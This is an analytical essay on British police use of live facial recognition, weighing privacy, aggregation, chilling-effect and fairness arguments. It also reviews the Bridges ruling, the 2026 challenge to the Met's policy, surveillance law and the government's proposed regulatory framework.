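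Two imaginary systems help to separate them. One is a police van that compares passers-by with a watchlist and, in under a second, deletes the template of anyone who does not match. The other is a network of a thousand cameras across a city that keeps everyone's template for a month, with the place and time, so staff can search for any face. The first resembles what the Met does now. No British city appears to have the second, but the 30-day search at Project NOLA in New Orleans works similarly.

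### Strangers see her but do not know her

A woman walking from a station to a clinic passes perhaps two hundred people. Any of them can see her, but most forget her within minutes and probably none knows her name. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argued in *Protecting Privacy in an Information Age* (1998) that people have a claim to privacy even in public. In her account, each setting has its own norms about who may learn what and whom they may tell. A neighbour who sees the woman near the clinic may say hello, but he breaks the norms of the street if he writes down the time and tells her employer, even though she hid nothing from him.

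Woodrow Hartzog and Evan Selinger give a more practical version in *Surveillance as Loss of Obscurity* (2015). Information is obscure when it is hard to find or interpret, and obscurity protects people because most snoopers give up when the work takes too much effort. Following one person around the clock for 30 days takes 720 hours of police time with one officer on duty at a time, or 4,320 with six. The police can do that to a few suspects but not to a whole city. With the month-long network, one officer could upload a photograph and get a rough version of the same record in seconds.

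The argument is that people in public reasonably rely on being hard to identify and follow, and that they lose something when a system makes it easy to do both, even if it reveals no secret.

Many people reply that nobody can expect privacy in the street. In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), police had used a radio beeper to follow a drum of chemicals by road. The US Supreme Court similarly held that a driver has no reasonable expectation of privacy in his movements on public roads, since anyone could have watched him go by.

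That is right about a single glance, but as a general rule it would also excuse a man who followed the woman from her front door every morning and noted each place she entered. Most people would call this stalking, even though he would see only what she showed to everybody. She does not expect any one of the many strangers who see a little of her day to see all of it.

Public acceptance of facial recognition also varies from one public place to another. The UK Government's *Public attitudes to police use of facial recognition technology* (2025) reports that 61% of 3,920 people surveyed in England and Wales found live matching acceptable in shopping centres and high streets, but only 38% did around places of worship and 37% in residential streets.

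### What a month of sightings adds up to

Aggregation means combining facts that reveal little separately into a record that reveals a lot. A person seen once beside a mosque could be taking a short cut, but sightings there every Friday at the same hour suggest worship. Nights at an address across town suggest an affair, and monthly visits to a room above a pub could mean involvement in a political group. If the sensitive information lies in the pattern, a rule applied to each sighting separately will miss the harm.

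American judges have been moving towards this view since 2012. The cases concern the Fourth Amendment, which protects people against unreasonable searches, and in each the court held that the police had conducted a search:

| Case | Source of the locations | Period | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Jones* (2012) | GPS tracker on a car | 28 days | 9–0 |
| *Carpenter* (2018) | Phone company records | 127 days | 5–4 |
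| *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle* (2021) | Aircraft over Baltimore | Daylight hours for six months | 8–7 |
| *Chatrie* (2026) | Google's location records | Two hours | 6–3 |

The majority in *Jones* relied on the fact that police had physically attached the tracker, but five of the nine justices suggested in separate opinions that long-term tracking could itself invade privacy. *Carpenter* involved no physical intrusion. The phone company's records contained 12,898 location points for a robbery suspect, or about 100 a day.

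Baltimore's aerial surveillance most closely resembles the camera network, because police recorded everybody first and decided later whom to follow. According to the Fourth Circuit's *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021), the aircraft photographed about 32 square miles every second and covered around 90% of the city for some 12 hours a day. Each person appeared as a single pixel. After a shooting or an armed robbery, contractors tracked people to and from the scene, and could add images from street cameras they had passed.

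An appeal panel at first saw no invasion of privacy in short-term tracking of "pixelated dots", according to the legal blog post *En Banc Court Shoots Down Aerial Surveillance Program* (2021). The full court disagreed because the programme let police draw conclusions "from the whole of individuals' movements". The full court's view is better because movements can help reveal who someone is even when the image doesn't show a face. For example, a dot that leaves the same house every morning and returns every evening probably represents someone who lives there.

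The ruling in *Chatrie* goes further than the argument about aggregation requires. The government argued that two hours of data was far less than the police had obtained in *Carpenter*. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) reports the majority's answer that even two hours can reveal deeply private activities. Two hours is too short to show much of a pattern, so the reasoning is closer to Nissenbaum's point about settings than to an argument about accumulated sightings. Justice Alito, dissenting, stressed that the period was short and that the data centred on a public place. The ruling concerned phones, which people carry indoors, so it does not settle what police may do with street cameras.

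Very few sightings are enough to single someone out. Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues, in *Unique in the Crowd* (2013), examined 15 months of phone records for 1.5 million people, with each place recorded only to the nearest mast and each time only to the hour. Four randomly chosen points were enough to distinguish 95% of the people from everyone else, and two were enough for more than half.

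A rough calculation shows why. Suppose 2,000 people pass a particular camera in a particular hour, in a city of nine million. If people moved about independently, the number of them who also passed a second camera in some other given hour would be 2,000 × 2,000 / 9,000,000, or about 0.4. Adding a third camera and hour would cut this to about 0.0001. Real people share trains and routines, so singling out one person usually takes more sightings than this suggests. But someone who had a photograph of the woman's face, or who knew four places she had been, perhaps from her social media posts, could probably pick out her record even if the network held no names.

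A month is also long enough to show habits. If the camera across from the clinic recognises her on 79% of passes, there is about an 80% chance that the network records at least three of her four weekly visits. The records would not show whether she was a patient, a cleaner or a friend giving someone a lift. People can therefore be harmed by wrong guesses about them as well as by right ones.

Defenders of live facial recognition answer that nobody can aggregate what the police have already deleted. This fully answers the concern for passers-by who are not on the watchlist, provided the deletion happens. In Baltimore, the police commissioner had told city officials that the police would delete unanalysed images after 45 days, but an audit found that the contractor kept everything for the first three months, because of technical problems and officers' unfamiliarity with the programme. After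 that, the contractor kept a whole day's images indefinitely if the police made even one request about relevant images from that day, and police requests covered most days. The police and the contractor did not delete most of the images until early 2021, and even then they kept 14.2% of the total.

Deleting the templates still leaves the video, and somebody could compute the templates again for as long as it exists. Gikay reports that the Met's system deletes the video after 31 days without anyone looking at it, while the Home Office's procedure for live matching in immigration work keeps no footage. Until its video is deleted, the Met relies on a rule against using it to build a record of people's movements.

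### Whether people stay away

Another argument is that people who expect to be watched will give up lawful things, such as going to a protest or a place of worship. This is a loss to them and to others, because a march is worth less to everyone if fewer people come. It can happen even if the police never misuse the system or never switch it on.

Most of the British evidence concerns what people say they would do. A report by the London Policing Ethics Panel, which advises City Hall, included a survey of more than 1,000 Londoners (London City Hall, *Ethics Panel sets out future framework for facial recognition software*, 2019). Fewer than one in five said they might stay away from events with live facial recognition, according to extracts from the report on a-n, a website for artists. The share was 38% among people aged 16 to 24 and 10% among those 55 and over. It was also higher among Asian,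 Black and mixed ethnic groups. Some people told the panel in interviews that they would be more likely to go because they would feel safer.

Liberty's *New Legal Framework for Law Enforcement Use of Biometrics, Facial Recognition* (2026), the human rights organisation's submission to the government, quotes only the figure for young people, which is about twice the overall figure.

The UK Government survey of January 2025 asked about a public area rather than an event:

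| If the police were using live matching in an area | Share |
|---|---|
| It would make no difference | 67% |
| Would consider avoiding the area or spending less time there | 17% |
| Would avoid it completely | 4% |
| Would be more willing to go there | 8% |
| Unsure | 5% |

Saying in a survey that you would avoid a street is easier than avoiding Croydon's main shopping street every week. The 4% is therefore probably a better guide to behaviour than the 17%, and even 4% could be too high.

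Evidence of what people actually do is scarcer and comes from other settings. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, quotes a Brooklyn imam who said people told him they would pray at home because of a police camera right outside the mosque. This is one man's report of how an unknown number of others behaved. In an experiment on a representative sample, Festic, Buchi and colleagues found that people censored themselves when they expected companies or the state to collect their data. They describe the loss of autonomy as subtle. Their experiment concerned the internet, where people can avoid typing something more easily than they can avoid walking to work.

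The largest study of cameras and protest comes from China. *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, presented at a conference in August 2026, used software to find cameras in 8.2 million street photographs and compared their locations with those of 136,330 protests. It found that cameras suppressed protest in the most heavily watched places, but only within 200 metres, and some protests may have moved 200 to 400 metres away. The number of cameras had no reliable effect on the total number of protests in a city, but cities whose police had bought facial recognition had fewer protests, especially where cameras were dense.

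Protesting three streets away is a small change in behaviour. The fall across whole cities is much more serious, but the study attributes it mainly to police finding organisers before a protest can grow. That is repression rather than a chilling effect, and British police do not treat organising a peaceful march as a reason to detain someone.

No published study appears to have measured whether live facial recognition keeps people away from British streets. Such a study would be fairly easy, since many town centres already count pedestrians. If the cameras kept 4% of shoppers away and the daily count normally varied by about 10%, it would take about 50 days with the cameras and 50 without for the drop to reach twice its standard error, a common test for ruling out chance. The Met ran 130 deployments in nine months, which would be enough, though they were spread over many sites.

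Courts can be reluctant to act on fear alone. *First Amendment Limitations on Public Disclosure of Protest Surveillance* (Valeska, 2021) describes *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), in which the US Supreme Court held that a "subjective chill" did not entitle people to challenge an army programme that monitored protest during the Vietnam War. The ruling concerns who may sue and does not show that the fear is harmless, although judges are right to ask for evidence that somebody changed their behaviour.

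People who avoid a van are not being irrational, because they cannot check whether the software has deleted anything. A police force might still say that they are mistaken about what the van stores and that the answer is better publicity. Their caution is likely to be greatest at protests. When police planned live matching around demonstrations on 16 May 2026, Big Brother Watch predicted in *Response to the use of live facial recognition at protests* (2026) that it would put many people off expressing their views. That is plausible, but nobody has published a before-and-after comparison of turnout.

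### Power that nobody has used yet

Some critics think the harm lies in the capacity to look people up, whether or not anyone uses it. The idea comes from republican political philosophy. In *Republicanism* (1997), Philip Pettit defines freedom as the absence of domination, meaning that nobody has the power to interfere with your choices as they please. By this definition, a slave with a kind master is not free, even if the master never gives an order, because he could give one at any time.

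On this view, anyone who can freely search a month of a city's movements has power over everyone in the city. A manager could find out which employees met a union organiser, and a minister could find out whom a journalist had lunch with. If only the searchers' good character prevents this, the people in the database depend on it. The people in charge also change, so it matters little who holds the power now.

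Big Brother Watch quotes the home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, as wanting technology to achieve what Jeremy Bentham intended with his Panopticon, "that the eyes of the state can be on you at all times". The Panopticon was a prison where inmates could never tell whether a guard was watching. The campaign group takes the remark as a vision for the country. The remark seems unlikely to reassure people, but it does not by itself establish a policy.

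Changes to existing tools provide better evidence. Liberty cites reporting that Metropolitan Police computers accessed PimEyes, a commercial search engine for faces, 2,337 times in three months. It also cites a police app that uses AI to pick "suspicious" journeys out of number-plate records. Searching everyone's journeys to decide whom to suspect is quite different from tracing a car that the police already suspect, and it needed no new cameras.

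The political scientist David Karpa describes a faster change in the United States. In late 2022, he and Michael Rochlitz asked Americans about an imaginary government platform that combined facial recognition, video and official databases. One version could identify people who had joined an unauthorised protest. In *We Asked Americans About Government Surveillance in 2022. Now It's Happening*, Karpa writes that immigration agents now scan people's faces with an app, and he considers the scenario to have become real. The app alone does less than the imagined platform, but it shows how quickly an agency can put face matching to a new use.

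This argument seems to condemn every useful police record. Officers could also abuse fingerprints, DNA profiles or a list of gun owners, but few people want to abolish those. Pettit would answer that power dominates people only when nobody controls it. A record is much less threatening if each search needs an outsider's approval and is logged, and if officers who misuse the record lose their jobs.

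That reply works, but the argument then shows only that a month-long network needs strong outside control, not that the network is wrong in itself. The network would still differ in scale, because it would cover everybody, while a DNA database mainly covers people the police have arrested. Controls can also weaken once police rely on a system. In a passage that a-n reproduces, the London Policing Ethics Panel warned that an established technology may be too difficult to halt, whatever harm it does.

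Uses do not always widen, however. Britain's number-plate database now keeps its records for one year instead of two, and the police superintendent in New Orleans paused her force's automatic alerts. Past cases of wider use are a good reason to set limits early, but they do not show that every limit will fail.

### Who passes the cameras most often

Facial recognition would affect people unequally even if it never made a mistake. The police choose where to put the cameras and whose faces to look for, and both choices can burden some groups more than others.

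Suppose two groups each have 100,000 people, and the watchlist includes 200 people from the first group and 100 from the second. If the software recognises both groups equally well and they pass the cameras equally often, it will flag twice as many people from the first. If the cameras are placed where the first group passes three times as often, the software will flag six times as many. Better software would find more people from both groups, but the ratio would still be six to one.

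Police watchlists draw mainly on custody photographs, so they reflect past decisions about whom to arrest. Sheng and colleagues found that in ten American cities cameras were concentrated in neighbourhoods with more non-white residents, even after adjusting for whether an area was commercial, industrial or residential. They did not test this for London. Most of the cameras they counted were ordinary ones, which their owners had installed for many reasons.

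In a freedom of information request, one person complained that the Metropolitan Police had used live facial recognition at the Notting Hill Carnival in August 2025 but not at the Unite the Kingdom rally three weeks later. The requester saw this as a disproportionate use of police resources against Black events. Comparing two events cannot establish that, because the police may have had different intelligence about each. Civil liberties groups also want the police not to use live facial recognition at any protest, which is how they treated the rally.

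Liberty cites an investigation which found that hundreds of children, some as young as 12, had been on watchlists. Police could not say exactly how many or why. The public needs to know why the children were listed before it can judge the practice, because looking for a missing child is very different from looking for a child suspected of theft.

Supporters reply that the police send cameras where there is most crime, and that the people who live there suffer most from it. In the UK Government survey, 45% of people thought live matching was always acceptable in high-crime areas and 14% thought so for low-crime areas, but most respondents probably do not live in the high-crime areas. The supporters' reply is fair if residents get safer streets in return, but the published results from Croydon cannot show whether they do. Liberty adds that repeated deployments in one community may damage its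 trust in the police, and arrest figures do not measure that damage.

### Nothing to hide

The common saying that those with nothing to hide have nothing to fear is nearly right for the van. If the software works properly, nobody learns anything about a passer-by who is not on the watchlist, not even her name. The main exception is someone the software wrongly flags, who may have to prove who he is.

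Wanting to keep your movements from particular people is different from hiding a crime. A woman may not mind a police officer knowing that she goes to a clinic, but she may mind her employer or a violent former husband finding out. Someone interviewing for another job, or a civil servant who tells a journalist about waste, has done nothing wrong but may not want an employer to know. Any of them could suffer if an insider sold the camera network's records, and in Moscow the price was about $200.

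A more careful version of the argument is that hardly anyone would look at most of the records before they expired, and that a slight loss of privacy for each person is worth it if the police catch more murderers. This is a serious argument, but it depends on how well the operator controls access and on how many crimes the network would solve that ordinary detective work would not. It also leaves out people who lose something without appearing in the records, such as the members of the public who never hear about the waste because the civil servant decides not to meet the journalist.

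### What a sign can and cannot do

Police put up signs near live facial recognition cameras so that people can choose to go another way. Liberty quotes College of Policing guidance that signs should give people time "to exercise their right not to walk into the zone of recognition". Forces should also announce deployments in advance unless there is an urgent threat or the announcement would defeat the purpose.

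A sign can produce consent only if a person notices it, understands what the camera does, has a reasonable alternative and can turn round without attracting suspicion. Liberty found that a Met post on the morning of a Croydon deployment in February 2026 had 350 views two days later. The fixed cameras in Croydon scanned about 20,000 faces on an average day of operation, so even if every view came from someone who later passed them, fewer than 2% of those scanned would have seen the post. The signs in the street presumably reached more people.

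If the only entrance to a hospital is inside the zone of recognition, a patient who walks in has not agreed to anything. *Chatrie* is a useful comparison, although it concerned a different country and technology. Google's users had switched on location tracking themselves, so they had done much more to agree than a pedestrian who walks past a sign. The majority still held that the users had not given up their privacy, partly because Google's requests did not describe in detail how much it would collect.

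Signs serve as notice, which helps people avoid one van and lets journalists and campaigners see what the police are doing. They do not provide the consent or opt-out that nearly half the public wanted in the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Beyond face value* (2019). Police forces rely on general common law powers, as Big Brother Watch notes, so they do not need passers-by to agree. Liberty wants 14 days' notice and a central register of deployments. These would make the notice more useful but would not help much with a camera network, since someone who wanted to avoid a thousand cameras would have to plan every journey around them.

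### The van and the network compared

The arguments give quite different results for the two systems:

| Argument | The van | The network |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy in public | Weak for passers-by, stronger for people on the list | Strong |
| Aggregation | Does not apply while deletion works | Strong |
| Chilling effects | Applies to people who fear the van, whatever it stores | Probably stronger, but unmeasured |
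| Power and widening purposes | Applies mainly to what the van could become | Strong without outside control |
| Unequal burden | Applies to who gets stopped | Applies to stops and to stored records |

The strongest objections to a single facial recognition van concern where the police send it and whom they put on the list. The police could answer most of these objections by spreading deployments evenly, limiting them to serious offences and storing no video. The van records nobody's journey, so campaigners exaggerate when they call it mass tracking. They have more reason to object that it checks people whom the police do not suspect of anything. Reasonable people can disagree about whether that is a serious wrong when nobody learns who those people are, and the Court of Appeal thought the effect on them negligible.

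Outside control would make the network less dangerous but would not remove every objection. If staff needed a judge's permission for each search, a minister could not look up a journalist on a whim. But a thief could still steal the database, which would hold a month of everyone's movements, and people who distrusted the controls might still stay at home.

The difference between the systems also shrinks as the police add cameras. If a thousand vans or fixed cameras all deleted non-matches immediately, no one could find out where the woman in the green coat went last week. But if the police added her to the watchlist tonight, they could probably find her tomorrow, and if they kept the alerts they could follow her from then on. Instant deletion protects only the journeys people have already made, so the privacy of their future journeys depends on who may add a face to the list, and for what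 reason.

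## What British law permits, and what new rules would change

British police forces decide whose faces go on a watchlist, under policies they write themselves. Parliament has made detailed rules for DNA and fingerprints, as the Home Office noted in its consultation, but not for facial recognition. The courts have had to decide whether general law and police policies are enough, and so far they have ruled only on checking faces against a watchlist at a single location.

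### Interference, legality and proportionality

Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life, and the Human Rights Act 1998 makes British public bodies respect it. A court hearing a complaint about surveillance asks three questions:

1. Does the measure interfere with private life?
2. If it does, is it "in accordance with the law"?
3. Is it proportionate to a legitimate aim, such as preventing crime?

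Live facial recognition interferes with a person's private life in the legal sense, even if the software deletes the result within a second, because it extracts data that uniquely identifies them. The High Court decided this in 2019, and the police now accept it. An officer who only photographs someone in the street does not usually interfere with their private life in this sense.

The police need a legal basis for using cameras, and their common law duty to prevent and detect crime provides one. Holgate and Farbey explain that this duty covers CCTV, number-plate cameras and facial recognition, while physically intrusive methods such as taking fingerprints need a statute. The rules must also be public and clear enough for people to foresee roughly when the police will use the power. A published police policy can count, so the rules need not be in an act of Parliament, but more intrusive measures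 need more precise rules.

Two cases on stop and search show how courts apply this test. In *Gillan* (2010) the European Court of Human Rights rejected a British anti-terrorism power that let an officer stop people on a hunch, without suspecting them of anything. In *Roberts* (2015) the UK Supreme Court accepted a power aimed at knife crime, which required a reasonable belief based on evidence, a defined area, a time limit and a written record.

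Clear rules can still be disproportionate. If a law required the police to record everyone's movements in London all day, its effects would be easy to foresee, but a court could still find that it went much too far. However, both British cases on live facial recognition were decided mainly on whether the rules were clear enough.

### Who and where in Bridges

South Wales Police scanned Ed Bridges's face while he was shopping in Cardiff in December 2017, and again at an anti-arms protest in March 2018, according to New Law Journal's *Surveillance technology unlawful* (2020). He was not on a watchlist and nobody stopped him. He lost in the High Court, but the Court of Appeal upheld three of his five grounds in *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales* (2020). Deka Chambers' *Judgment in Bridges* (2020) calls this a narrow victory.

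His most important win was on legality. The judges found that the force's rules left two questions too open:

- Who could be on the list? Some categories were objective, such as people wanted on a warrant. But the list could also include "other persons where intelligence is required", which could mean almost anyone.
- Where could the cameras go? None of the force's documents had any criteria for this.

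The other two successful grounds were that the force's data protection assessment was flawed and that the force had not done enough to check the software for racial and sex bias.

The software automatically deleted the data of anyone who did not match, almost instantly and before any person could see it. The judges called this safeguard "crucial" and said that a force's policy should make it compulsory.

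Bridges lost his argument that the use of the cameras was disproportionate. The judges thought the effect on him was negligible, and that it did not count for more because the cameras had scanned many other people too. They said that assessing proportionality takes judgement and cannot be done by multiplying the effect on one person by the number of people scanned.

### If the police kept the sightings

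The court's reasoning is sound as a statement about one man's rights, since scanning a stranger behind Bridges did not reduce Bridges's own privacy any further. It is less useful for deciding policy, where the number of people affected matters. A council considering a £1 charge, for example, would want to know whether a hundred people or a hundred thousand would have to pay it. Under the Met's own policy, a deployment is less likely to be proportionate the more people it affects.

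This reasoning would not help the police defend a network that stored everyone's sightings. The court refused to add up small effects on many different people, but such a network would record the same person many times, and together those sightings would reveal things about them that no single sighting could. The effect on each person would probably no longer be negligible.

The judges also declined to apply two earlier cases because the facts were so different. In *S and Marper* (2008), the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Britain for keeping, with no time limit, the fingerprints and DNA of people who had been acquitted or never charged. In *Tele2 and Watson* (2016), the European Union's top court restricted laws that made phone companies keep data on everyone's communications, including the location of their phones. It also required a court or an independent body to approve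 access to the data, except in urgent cases. The Court of Appeal treated the second case as different partly because it rested on EU law and concerned covert surveillance.

Keeping a month of face sightings would be much closer to both cases, because the records would cover people whom nobody suspected and show where they had been. There would still be differences, since the sightings would be kept for a month rather than indefinitely, people can see the cameras, and Britain has left the EU. The police could also point to number plate records, which they keep for a year under general law. We think a court would probably demand far more precise rules for such a network than for a van, and might well want someone outside the police to approve searches, but would not necessarily forbid the network.

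Bridges's barrister, Dan Squires, asked the judges to consider a future in which the police connected facial recognition to the country's CCTV and could track people's movements. He relied on a dissenting opinion by Lord Kerr, who thought judges should assess "the potential reach of the power rather than its actual use". The judges declined to consider hypothetical cases and said courts could deal with other uses if they arose.

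Because of how courts normally work, they will probably rule on a tracking network only after someone has built it and a person it affects has found out about it. Nikolay Glukhin, whom the Moscow police traced through the underground, waited almost four years for his judgment.

### The stop at London Bridge

On 23 February 2024 the Met's cameras near London Bridge station flagged Shaun Thompson, who volunteers with young people to prevent violence. The software had matched him to his brother, whom the courts wanted for breaching bail after he allegedly inflicted grievous bodily harm on Thompson. The officers doubted the match but questioned Thompson anyway, and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give his fingerprints. They let him go after he showed them a picture of his passport on his phone and they checked their records on his brother.

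Big Brother Watch's *Met Police face major legal challenge* says the officers held him for almost 30 minutes and repeatedly asked for his fingerprints, although he showed them several identity documents. The Met's policy is now that an alert alone is not enough to justify an arrest, search or detention.

Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, sued in May 2024. Carlo had stayed away from a demonstration at the King's coronation because the police had announced they would use facial recognition there. The Met had decided in March to review its policy, and it published a new one in September. It later paid Thompson to settle his original claim, so the judges never ruled on whether the stop was lawful. The case that reached court in January 2026 was about the new policy.

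That policy allows live facial recognition in three situations, which the Met calls use cases:

| Use case | Where the cameras may go | Who may be on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Hotspots | Small areas with high or fast-rising crime, or where missing people are likely to be, and access routes within about 300 metres | Suspects, people wanted by the courts and people under certain orders; at missing-person hotspots, all the missing people the Met is looking for |
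| Protective security | In and around important infrastructure, or public events where intelligence points to a threat | Suspects, people wanted by the courts, people convicted of terrorism offences and people banned from the area, among others |
| Specific intelligence | Anywhere that intelligence suggests a particular person is likely to be | Suspects in serious crimes, people wanted by the courts, missing or vulnerable people and some victims of serious crime |

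### Why the 2026 claim failed

The claimants argued that the policy gave officers too much freedom to choose where to put the cameras. The judges answered that a broad power is arbitrary only if an officer could use it on a whim, and they found that the policy prevented this. An officer has to apply in writing, and a more senior officer has to decide that the deployment is proportionate. The senior officer also has to consider sites such as clinics and places of worship, and the risk of deterring people from protesting.

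Squires objected that letting officers pick a hotspot using "operational experience" was too vague. The judges disagreed, because the experience has to show that the area's crime rate, or the rate at which crime is rising there, is in the top quarter for that part of London.

His main argument was that people on the list don't need any connection with the place. Someone who lives and commits crimes in south-west London could be on a list used in the north-east. The judges found a partial link, since some suspects can go on the list only if their alleged offence is of a type common in that hotspot. But the Met accepted that there was no such link for suspects in serious crimes, people wanted by the courts, or offenders whom the police and probation service jointly supervise. People wanted by the courts made up 57% of the Met's live facial recognition arrests in the year to September 2025.

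Holgate and Farbey replied that if a deployment is justified for finding some people, adding other names does not intrude further on passers-by. This is nearly right, but each added face gives every passer-by another chance of a false match, as when Thompson was stopped because of one name on a list of thousands.

In their ruling, the judges strongly endorsed the policy's clarity but said little about whether the Met uses the cameras too much. The claimants did not argue that the policy was disproportionate, and the judges said that any argument about race was "no more than faintly asserted". The judges also noticed that the Met appeared to have used the same watchlist in more than one place, but they drew no conclusion because this concerned how officers applied the policy and was not part of the claimants' case.

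William Page, who teaches law at Birmingham, argues on the legal blog Inforrm that this narrow approach left the wider legality of the Met's practice undecided. He calls the weak argument on discrimination a missed opportunity. Thompson has said he intends to appeal, and Big Brother Watch asks supporters to help pay for it in *Facial recognition fight*. An appeal limited to the same ground would not decide whether the deployments are proportionate.

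### How much of London the police may cover

The claimants also tried to show that the policy hardly limited the police. Martin Utley, a professor of operational research at University College London, estimated that the Met could put cameras in 85% of its area. He counted 47% as crime hotspots and another 38% as access routes to them.

Lindsey Chiswick of the Met objected that this included back gardens, private buildings and the Thames. By the Met's count, hotspots cover 25% of London, and the parts where it could put cameras cover 7.6%. Utley then looked only at roads and paths, and found that 52% were in hotspots and 10% were on access routes, a total of 62%.

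| Estimate | Hotspots | With access routes | Measured as a share of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utley, first | 47% | 85% | All of London |
| Utley, second | 52% | 62% | Roads and paths |
| Met, all hotspot land | 25% | – | All of London |
| Met, usable hotspot land | 7.6% | – | All of London |

Much of the gap between 47% and 25% probably comes from the definition of a hotspot. An area qualifies if either its crime rate or its rate of increase in crime is in the top quarter. If the two measures were unrelated, about 44% of areas would qualify (1 − 0.75 × 0.75). If no area qualified on both, 50% would. Utley's 47% falls between these figures. The Met would get 25% by ranking areas on a single score.

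The figures of 62% and 7.6% can both be correct because they are shares of different things. If roads and paths took up 15% of London's land, usable hotspots covering 7.6% of all land would contain about half of the roads and paths, close to Utley's 52%. The Met's smaller figure therefore does not show that Londoners could easily avoid the cameras.

The Met pointed out that its crime hotspots vary a great deal. Its cameras detected about 97 faces a minute at Westfield in Shepherd's Bush but only nine in Thornton Heath, and busy places such as Tower Bridge and the Tate Modern do not qualify as hotspots. That is a fair answer to the claim that the police can choose any crowded place they like. But neither side measured how many people walk through the hotspots. The most useful figure for judging how much the policy affects Londoners would be the share who pass through one on an ordinary day.

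The judges refused to admit Utley's reports because the size of the area a policy covers does not settle whether it is lawful. They had to decide whether the policy was clear, and a rule can be clear however much ground it covers. They also noted that nobody had challenged the Met's choice of the top quarter instead of, say, the top tenth. The reach of the cameras would matter much more in a case about proportionality, and it should matter to Parliament.

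### When following one person needs authorisation

Britain already has rules about watching a particular person in secret. Under the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000, surveillance in public places is "directed surveillance" if it meets all of these conditions:

- It is covert, meaning that the police carry it out in a way intended to keep the person unaware of it.
- It is for a specific investigation or operation.
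- It is likely to produce private information about someone.
- It is not an immediate response to events, where there would be no time to get authorisation.

Under the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000, a police superintendent can normally authorise covert surveillance of a person through public cameras for three months if it is necessary and proportionate. Police who do this without authorisation do not commit a crime under the act, but they risk breaching the person's right to private life, and a judge may exclude the evidence. The Home Office's code of practice on covert surveillance sets out how the rules apply to ordinary street cameras.

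A control-room operator who sees the woman in the green coat steal a phone needs no authorisation to follow her from camera to camera until officers arrive, because the operator is responding to something that has just happened. If detectives suspect her of handling stolen phones and ask the control room to follow her secretly for a week, they should get authorisation, because she does not know that the police are using the cameras to watch her, even though the cameras are in plain view. A sign saying that the cameras match faces would not change this, since it would not tell her that she was the target.

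If the detectives wait until the end of the week and trace her through the recordings, they generally need no authorisation for directed surveillance, although data protection law still applies. The code treats the use of ordinary CCTV recordings after a crime as overt, because nobody was secretly targeting her when the cameras filmed her.

This difference made sense when tracing someone through a week of recordings took several officers many days. With good search software and stored templates, the detectives could get much the same record by searching afterwards as by following her live. The search would be faster, but the 2000 act would leave it largely unregulated while still regulating the live tracking.

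The Met's policy for live facial recognition applies only to overt use. The 2026 judgment did not address covert use, so police would need a separate legal basis to put a suspect on a watchlist and follow her through the city without stopping her.

### Councils and shops

Councils face tighter rules than the police on directed surveillance. A magistrate must approve it, and it must normally concern either an offence with a maximum sentence of at least six months in prison or the sale of alcohol or tobacco to children, so a council cannot secretly follow someone to see whether they drop litter. If the police ask a council to follow a suspect on its cameras, the police would normally obtain the authorisation.

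Councils and police forces in England and Wales must also take account of the Surveillance Camera Code of Practice, under which a camera system should have a clear purpose and store no more than that purpose requires. Shops don't have to follow the code. The Human Rights Act doesn't bind them directly either, and the rules on directed surveillance apply only to public bodies.

The main limit on shops is data protection law, which treats face templates used to identify people as especially sensitive. A shop has to show that it needs them for a purpose the law recognises, such as preventing crime, and that a less intrusive method would not be enough. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, investigated the watchlist company Facewatch and closed the case in 2023, after Facewatch agreed to changes including concentrating on repeat offenders and people who had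 committed significant offences. The ICO can impose large fines, but it does not approve each watchlist in advance.

*Information Commissioner's response to Home Office Consultation on a new legal framework* (2026) supports responsible police use of facial recognition and says that data protection law must remain central under any new framework. That would help with tracking, because the law applies to any information about an identifiable person, including a record of her movements made by following her coat from camera to camera. However, the law relies on general tests such as necessity, and the Court of Appeal found in 2020 that it was not enough on its own to make police facial recognition lawful.

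### The government's plan

On 4 November 2026 the government set out what it would put in place of these scattered rules. According to the Home Office, the plan has five main parts:

- A law will require police facial recognition to be intelligence-led and proportionate, and will allow it only when officers believe that "wanted people could be present in an area".
- An independent watchdog will oversee police use of current and future technologies. In extreme cases it will be able to seek a court injunction to stop a force from using them.
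- Police technologies will have to pass independent tests for bias by age, sex and race.
- A statutory code of practice will set standards for every police force.
- A separate code will cover businesses that use facial recognition against crime.

The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), its formal response to the consultation, goes further by extending the planned law to other public bodies and to "similar technologies" beyond facial recognition. The rules are due to appear in a Police Reform Bill for England and Wales, according to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026). In Scotland, ministers intend to make sure that police use is lawful before any deployments begin, according to Computer Weekly's *Scottish minister clarifies police facial-recognition approach* (2026).

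The requirement that wanted people could be present would rule out very little if the watchlist were long. In Ilford, with nearly 17,000 people on the list, the Met's cameras correctly flagged one of them about every half hour. An officer could honestly believe that someone on a list that long might walk down almost any busy street in London. The requirement would be much stricter if officers had to expect particular people, or if the law limited the length of the list.

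### Would the plan stop tracking?

The plan deals mainly with checks against a list. None of the measures announced so far would clearly prevent the police from building a record of people's movements:

| Practice | What the government has announced | What would limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping sightings of passers-by | No maximum period | A duty in the law to delete non-matches at once |
| Searching recordings from many cameras for one person | A general promise of proportionate use | Outside approval for long or wide searches |
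| Following people by their clothes | Possible cover under "similar technologies" | A definition based on what the software does |
| Tracking by shops and other private networks | A separate code | Limits on sharing and storage, with penalties |

The most important gap in the law concerns how long the police can keep biometric data. Instant deletion now depends on police forces' own policies, which they wrote partly because of the *Bridges* ruling. One clause could make it a legal requirement without affecting the arrests the police make now. The Home Office says the government consulted on retention periods, so the bill or the code could still set a limit.

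The plan is more promising for tracking that doesn't use faces. JUSTICE, a law reform charity, proposes rules based on what a tool does, covering anything used for law enforcement that identifies, matches, monitors or profiles people (JUSTICE (2026)). These rules would cover a search for someone in a green coat, which a definition limited to biometrics might not, because a coat is not part of the body.

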